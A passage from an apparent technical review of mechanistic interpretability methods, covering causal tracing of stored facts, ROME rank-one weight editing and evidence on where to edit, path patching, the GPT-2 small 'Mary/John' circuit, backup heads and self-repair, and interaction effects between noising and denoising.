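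Madame de Montesson is a different kind of exception, because the model predicts her place of death mainly from the word "Madame". The model may not have stored the fact, and may just be predicting a likely place for someone with a French title. In another case, no window of MLPs within the subject was decisive, and the model seems to have inferred from the word "performing" that the person played the piano. The 1,000 "known" facts therefore include some lucky guesses. Meng and colleagues don't report how many, so we can't tell how much they affect the averages.

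### Other models

Meng and colleagues found the same two sites in GPT-J, with MLPs dominant at the early site and attention at the late site. Attention at the last subject token in the first few layers mattered more than it did in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that a model with fewer layers has to gather the subject's name in one or two layers, which concentrates the effect.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models, with 100 facts that each model could recall correctly. Their results are evidence against this explanation, because early attention did not stand out in some models with few layers, such as GPT-2 small and medium. The GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar MLP pattern. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, early attention at the last subject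 token also had a large effect.

Choe and colleagues then took the layers where the effects were most concentrated and replaced their outputs with corrupted values. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, replacing the MLP outputs reduced the average indirect effect by 84%, while replacing the attention outputs reduced it by 8%. In GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 70% for the MLPs and 31% for attention.

Choe and colleagues suspected that the test underestimates attention, because information can reach its destination by another route. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens were related to the subject. In most Qwen models, removing early attention greatly reduced that number. They conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

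The experiments don't establish this. If early attention gathers the parts of the name at the last subject token, removing that attention leaves the MLPs with no subject to look up, wherever the model stores the fact. That would also explain why restoring attention helps so much. The results support the claim that Qwen gathers the name in fewer layers more strongly than the claim that it has moved its facts out of the MLPs.

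*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both the early and late sites in every text-only language model it tested, using attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation of activation patching. At the early site, however, it found effects in both MLPs and attention, and across all the subject tokens. In three LLaVA models, which add image input to a language model, only the late site was active.

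*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. The early site was again at the last subject token and consisted mainly of MLPs. Attention in these models works in both directions, so the first token of a name could collect information from the other tokens just as well as the last one could. GPT's one-way attention therefore can't be the only reason the early site is at the last subject token.

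Diffusion language models also allow a more natural form of corruption. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces facts in one of them, LLaDA-8B, by replacing the subject with the mask token, which the model already encounters in training. In LLaDA-8B, attention in the first layer builds the state that the early MLPs then take as input. The same split between attention and MLPs could explain the results for Qwen.

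## Whether tracing shows where to edit a fact

Since tracing alone can't show that MLP weights store a fact, Meng and colleagues then edited the weights. If a middle-layer MLP stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, rewriting that link should make GPT-2 XL say the tower is in another city, such as Paris, however the question is worded, without changing where it places other landmarks. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), largely achieved this. A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing results for a particular fact give almost no information about which layer to edit to change that fact.

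### Rewriting one association

The first weight matrix of an MLP, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the state at a token into a longer vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the output that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v = Wk$ for each key $k$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. They assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

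$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

An edit should add a new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$, and disturb the old ones as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, and setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

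$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller along directions that existing keys use heavily. Suppose keys have two entries, the memory has a single output with weights (2, 1), and $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. For the new key (1, 1) the memory returns 3, and we want 8. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), $\Lambda$ is 5/1.25 = 4, and the new weights are (3, 5), which return 8. The first weight, which applies to the entry that existing keys use more, rises by 1, and the second rises by 4.

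Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. For $k_*$, they ran the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaged the keys at the last subject token, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. For $v_*$, they used gradient descent to find an output vector $z$ that makes the model give the new answer $o^*$:

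$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\Big(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\Big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, the $x_j$ are the random texts, and $m:=z$ means that $z$ replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The second term penalises changes to what the model predicts after $p'$, a prompt such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. This search is a form of activation patching in which the new activation comes from an optimiser rather than from a run on another input.

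An edit's success on the prompt itself is weak evidence about where the model stores the fact, because the optimiser has already found a vector that produces the answer, and the update formula guarantees that the edited layer returns this vector for $k_*$. Paraphrases and related subjects are more informative tests.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer (99.6%). On paraphrases, ROME did worse than two editors that Meng and colleagues had trained on zsRE data. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, but no editor changed it by more than one point, because the unrelated facts were too different from the edited ones to reveal much damage.

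CounterFact is a harder test because its new answers are false and initially unlikely, and its control prompts concern similar subjects. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. In the table, the first two scores are the share of prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer still has the higher probability.

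| Model and editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

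ROME was the only editor that did well on all three. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, an error it also made before the edit. But ROME changes only what the model retrieves from the subject's name, so changing its output for "the iconic landmark in Seattle" takes a separate edit.

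These comparisons don't isolate the effect of location, because the editors changed different layers in different ways. A search over the layers of GPT-2 XL found that fine-tuning worked best at layer 1, or at layer 0 when weight changes were limited. Both are far below the middle layers. In GPT-J, fine-tuning without this limit worked best at layer 21. So even in these experiments, the best layer depended on the editing method.

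A better test of location keeps the editing method fixed and varies where it is applied. Meng and colleagues ran ROME at many combinations of layer and token, and it worked best at the last subject token. At that token, both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers, and generalisation was highest at layer 18. They took this as confirmation that tracing had shown where the model stores facts.

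The result for the token also has a simpler explanation. ROME needs a key that identifies the subject and stays much the same however the question continues. Before the last subject token the name is incomplete, and after it the state depends on the wording of the question. The last subject token would therefore be a good place to edit even if the model's own lookup happened somewhere else. The result for the layers is harder to explain away, but it compares averages over many facts. If traces show where the model stores each fact, they should also predict which layer is best for editing that fact.

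### The test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J, with 652 CounterFact facts that the model could complete correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers between 1 and 28. They measured success as the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P_{\text{original}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{original}}[o^*]}$$

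They scaled the tracing effect in the same way. They restored the MLP outputs of five layers, measured what share of the true answer's lost probability this recovered, and took the largest share at any token. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the usual editing range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score at layer 6, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. They then used regression to predict the rewrite score across all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained.

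ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was hardly any variation left for tracing to explain. Nearly all of the 94.7% of variance attributed to the choice of layer probably comes from layer 28, where no later attention layer remains to carry a change from the subject to the end of the prompt. Scores near zero there and near 98% everywhere else would be enough to produce about as much variance as the paper reports.

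The scores for paraphrases avoid this ceiling, and the layer explained 27.9% of their variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For an overall score that also included similar subjects, the relationship with tracing was slightly negative at most layers. The main conclusion therefore still holds, although the first regression makes it look stronger than it is.

The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, with windows of ten layers, and when Hase and colleagues used only the effect at the last subject token. Setting MLP outputs to zero predicted editing success no better than restoring them did. Tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, which is evidence against the explanation that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact.

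### Changing the editing task

Tracing and editing results may differ because inserting a false fact is a different task from restoring a true one. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks that resemble tracing in various ways, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They edited with ROME, its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers.

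| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

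Only fact forcing showed a noticeable positive relationship, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing alone explained about 10% of the variance there, but the choice of layer explained most of the same variance. Hase and colleagues reasonably conclude that the noisy input creates the relationship, because fact forcing is the only task that keeps the noise, and amplification has the same target without it. This makes sense, since tracing and fact forcing both require the model to recover an answer from a damaged name. But editing a model to handle noisy names has no practical use. The failure on erasure is more troubling, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with removing it.

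### Storage, passage and override

One explanation is that tracing finds where information passes through the model, which may not be where the weights store it. The route may change with the wording of the prompt, but the place where the fact is stored should not. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and found peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. Two phrasings for the Space Needle peaked at layers 14 and 18. These are single examples, and a shift of four layers is small when researchers often restore ten at once, but they fit this explanation better than storage in one fixed layer.

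ROME's average rewrite score was still above 96% at layer 25 of GPT-J, with only three layers left. Information passing through the traced layers doesn't by itself explain this. If the fact were stored before those layers, we would expect edits to succeed in early layers and fail in late ones. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit can override what the model has retrieved, whether it comes before or after the layers that normally supply the fact.

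This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact, but Hase and colleagues find it surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a study of BERT to show that changing the order of layers does little harm, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study to show that arbitrary swaps do a lot. ROME's success across layers supports the conjecture that a fact could be stored in any of them, but doesn't show that tracing has found where the model originally stored it.

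In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edit seems to override a stored fact rather than replace it. They converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer to see when an answer emerged. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace and left the rest of the computation alone, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The gap is large, although the example covers only one fact.

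If an edit doesn't cleanly replace one entry, that would also help explain why it can damage other knowledge. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and the model's activations came to mirror the rings. Editing one link with ROME distorted the representations of other entities, more so when the edit moved an entity further around its ring. They found similar distortions for the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. ROME could still be editing the right layer, since related facts may share weights there.

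Successfully editing a behaviour at one location may be weak evidence that the behaviour is localised there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca, that probes had linked to truthful answers. Adding a simple steering vector to these heads worked much better than adding one to random heads. But when they optimised the edits, 16 random heads often did just as well, and both sets performed nearly as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. Of the 24 single heads they chose at random, 5 also matched this performance.

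The experiment concerns truthfulness and probes, so it isn't direct evidence about causal tracing. But ROME also optimises the vector it inserts, and that vector only has to produce one chosen answer, like the directions that Makelov's group trained for individual facts. A strong enough optimiser can succeed at a place the model doesn't normally use. So ROME's success should add little to our confidence in the traces, and its success at other layers does little to refute them.

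Tracing may still correctly show how the unedited model recalls a fact. Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared it with two other methods in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. One estimated each MLP's influence from gradients, and the other set the MLP outputs in ten layers to zero. Both ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. This agreement makes it unlikely that the early site is only an effect of adding noise to the subject. But none of the three methods tests which weights store the fact.

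### Choosing one layer for every fact

Meng and colleagues found that the layers with large average effects were, on average, good layers to edit. Hase and colleagues found that differences between the traces of individual facts don't predict differences in how well the edits work. Both findings can be true if the same range of layers in a model is good for editing nearly every fact.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a modified version of ROME to compare editing every fact at the same layer with choosing the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, editing at the best single layer produced the new answer 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B. Trying every layer for each fact and choosing the best gave 100% in all three models, so tracing each fact to choose its layer could improve these results very little.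 The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where GPT-2 XL scored 82.6% with one layer and 89.0% with a separate choice for each fact.

Average traces help find a good layer to edit, but they don't reliably find the best one. On WikiBio, the layer that tracing selected in GPT-2 XL scored 68.9%. Datta and colleagues proposed choosing the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers align most strongly, and that layer scored 74.8%. Across datasets and editors, their method improved on tracing's overall score by about 2% on average. Tracing still beat picking a layer at random.

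Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model and compared editing success with average tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with large tracing effects. We would expect this if edits can override the model's own recall. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. This supports using tracing to choose a general location, but the paper compares a few settings rather than individual facts, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

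Many editing methods still start by tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect peaks at layer 4. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also compares eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Park and Jo chose layers by editing success alone. The best window was layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 and 4 to 7 in Dream, even though Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

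## Circuits, backup components and interaction effects

Causal tracing and fact editing both deal with one place in the network at a time. Most behaviours involve several components that pass information to one another. These components and their connections are called a circuit. An ordinary swap doesn't reveal the connections, because everything downstream of the swapped component recomputes. If swapping head A changes the answer, A may write to the output directly, or it may send something to head B that changes what B writes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate these cases, and used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

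### Patching one path

Path patching changes what one component sends to another while the other routes stay as they were. For a sender (an attention head) and a receiver (such as the input of a later head), it takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the base prompt and store those too.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender set to its source value and every other head frozen at its base value. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
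4. Run the base prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

Because the other heads are frozen in the third run, the sender's change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, the researcher uses the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the running total. Written out in full, the input appears once for each path:

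$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies are equal. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples it, and the base input is 1. The output is then 3(2+1)+2+1 = 12. Giving only $x_3$ the source value 2 patches the path through both layers and raises the output to 3(4+1)+2+1 = 18. An ordinary swap of the first layer's output changes both $x_3$ and $x_1$ and raises the output to 20. So 6 points of the 8-point increase pass through the second layer, and 2 go straight to the output.

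Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Newport Folk" appears early in a passage and "Newport" appears again later, an induction head raises the score of "Folk". In the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head looks for that mark. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%, partly because one head also raised the score of any word that had appeared before, whatever came next.

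### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object ("Mary") a higher score than the subject ("John") in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

"Interpretability in the Wild" took its source prompts from the ABC distribution, which uses the same sentences with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so nothing determines the answer. The paper then worked backwards from the output. Path patching to the final state identified the heads that write the answer, path patching to those heads' inputs identified the heads that influence them, and so on towards the start of the sentence.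 The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find this mark and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" (S is for subject) |
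| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy a name mainly when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is good. When Wang and colleagues fed names through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

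They also used swaps to find out what the S-inhibition heads carry. These heads could be passing on the name "John" or the place where it first occurred, so Wang and colleagues took their outputs from prompts in which one or both of these had changed. The results fit a simple sum, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

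$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both reversed, the sum predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favors "John" about as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name, so the information the heads pass on is largely a position in the sentence.

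### Testing the circuit as a whole

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average on ABC prompts, leaving the MLPs alone, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a faithful circuit can leave out components that the full model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a simple example in which an incomplete circuit is perfectly faithful. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them reproduces it.

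Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should give similar scores. The scores were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a greedy search for counterexamples found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the worst sets mixed heads from several groups in ways that nobody has explained.

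The faithfulness score also depends on how one removes the remaining heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that replacing them with activations from individual ABC prompts gave systematically lower scores than using averages. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score. The 87% figure is therefore specific to the test that produced it.

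The circuit did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

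### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the model without those heads showed that other heads now wrote the answer. The researchers took the eight strongest that didn't belong to another group and called them backup name movers. The cut-off was arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers.

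They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off activations and so favours models that still work when parts are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the behaviour, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

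McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of an attention layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from another prompt and later layers respond to the change. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

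Only part of this recovery came from other attention layers taking over. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was removed. This restores some of the answer's score even though these MLPs are not backup components.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied enormously between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

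Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output aligned with those of the other components makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. A head in the last layer can therefore appear to have a backup even though no later component could compensate for its removal.

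*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even during normal operation, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2. The correction grows and shrinks with the previous layer's output, so weakening one layer should also weaken the next layer's correction. This would make the first layer look less important than its direct effect suggests.

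Scores computed only on the intact model cannot detect a backup head that does nothing until another head fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each head's effect with and without the name movers present, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. Documented backups ranked above other heads 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had defined the backups by what they did after the name movers were removed. Stronger evidence comes from removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, which lowered the figure to about 40%, worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

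### When noising and denoising disagree

Backups also explain why the two directions of patching can give opposite answers. Suppose two components, A and B, affect an output that is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a case where either component is enough (an OR gate) with one where the model needs both (an AND gate). The last column adds a case where each contributes half.

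| | Either suffices | Both needed | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one clean | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Effect of noising A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When a behavior depends on two components, A and B, denoising A restores it only if A is sufficient alone, while noising A disrupts it only if B is not sufficient alone. Noising one component at a time therefore misses both when they are redundant, and denoising one at a time misses both when each needs the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of the redundant case in which any number of components carry the same information, and patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one does not.

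An AND relation can also arise in a chain. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words to predict "Prize". When both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output doesn't recover the prediction because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because the neuron computed it from both clean words. Denoising therefore tends to find the end of a chain and miss the beginning.

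In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do. In their experiments, OR connections typically joined alternative routes for the same function, while AND connections joined different functions that the model needed together. However, the labels depend on the threshold for counting a connection as found. If one test is stricter than the other, some additive connections will be mislabelled.

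### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a number on the disagreement. Let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $m$ and $m'$ be a component's outputs on them. Write $Y(a, m')$ for the logit difference when the model runs on the clean input but the component has its corrupted value. There are four possible forward passes:

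| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | $Y(a, m)$, the clean run | $Y(a, m')$, noising |
| Corrupted input | $Y(a', m)$, denoising | $Y(a', m')$, the corrupted run |

The noising effect is the difference across the top row, and the denoising effect is the difference across the bottom row. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a,m) - Y(a,m') - Y(a',m) + Y(a',m')$$

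The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. In the OR case this is 0 = 1 − 1, and in the AND case 1 = 0 + 1. The interaction is zero when contributions add, and it was nearly zero for the attention heads that Vig's group tested on pronouns.

The names for these effects are easy to confuse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". Vig's group and Meng and colleagues call the denoising effect the "indirect effect".

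How large can the interaction get? Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that point. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the network computes from the stream. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs. If the rest of the network were linear there, the curvature and the interaction would both be zero. For example, suppose the output is the product of the component's value and one other number. The component goes from 1 to 3 and the other number from 2 to 5. The four outputs are 15, 5, 6 and 2, so the noising effect is 15 − 5 = 10, the denoising effect is 6 − 2 = 4, and the interaction is 6. The bound is also 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. In general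 the interaction can be far below the bound, so a large distance between the prompts makes a large interaction possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### What the interaction does to the "Mary" circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of normal and ABC prompts. In the table, 9.9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
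|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

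Head 9.9 can nearly produce the answer alone, but noising it does little harm to the model's answer. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case. It ranks second by denoising, yet noising it slightly improves the answer, so pruning heads by their noising effect would remove it. The heads early in the chain show the opposite pattern. Restoring the output of head 5.5 in an ABC run does almost nothing, which makes sense because the ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", and a signal to avoid the repeated name can't help when the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

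Choosing more similar prompts can shrink the interaction, but it can also hide relevant heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted prompts by replacing key tokens with similar ones, the two rankings nearly agreed, but all four induction heads fell out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, had ranked second by noising with ABC prompts. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.996 down to 0.10 across the cases they compared, so researchers can't assume that the choice of direction is harmless.

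They then replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with their ABC outputs. Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When every head has its ABC output, the last position receives exactly what an ABC prompt would give it, so "Mary" and "John" get about equal logits. The larger drop from replacing only the circuit means that the remaining heads push the model towards "John" without it.

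Replacing the 118 remaining heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been replaced. Replacing both sets therefore lowers the score by about 2.5 less than the sum of the separate reductions. The drop of 1.44 is 39% of the 3.68, so by this test of faithfulness the circuit keeps only about 61% of the behaviour, well below the original 87%. This is in line with what Miller and colleagues found about tests that use individual prompts.

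In the same measurements, three of the four backups that resemble name movers (heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they are better described as weaker name movers that are always active. Head 10.2 does act as a backup, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are absent. But a much larger change occurs outside the backup group, in negative name mover 10.7, whose effect goes from −1.25 with the name movers present to +0.27 without them. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from a head that stops suppressing the answer, similar to the late MLPs in Chinchilla.

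Redundancy also appears in another GPT-2 circuit, which completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Noising the MLP in layer 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and noising the one in layer 2 reduces it by 0.517, but noising both reduces it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined importance.

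### Does an effect carry over?

Circuit explanations often use an effect measured in one state of the model to predict what will happen in another. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine when patching one component at a time can support such predictions. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute, and patching B leaves A unchanged, so no single patch shows the effect of setting B to a chosen value when A has changed.

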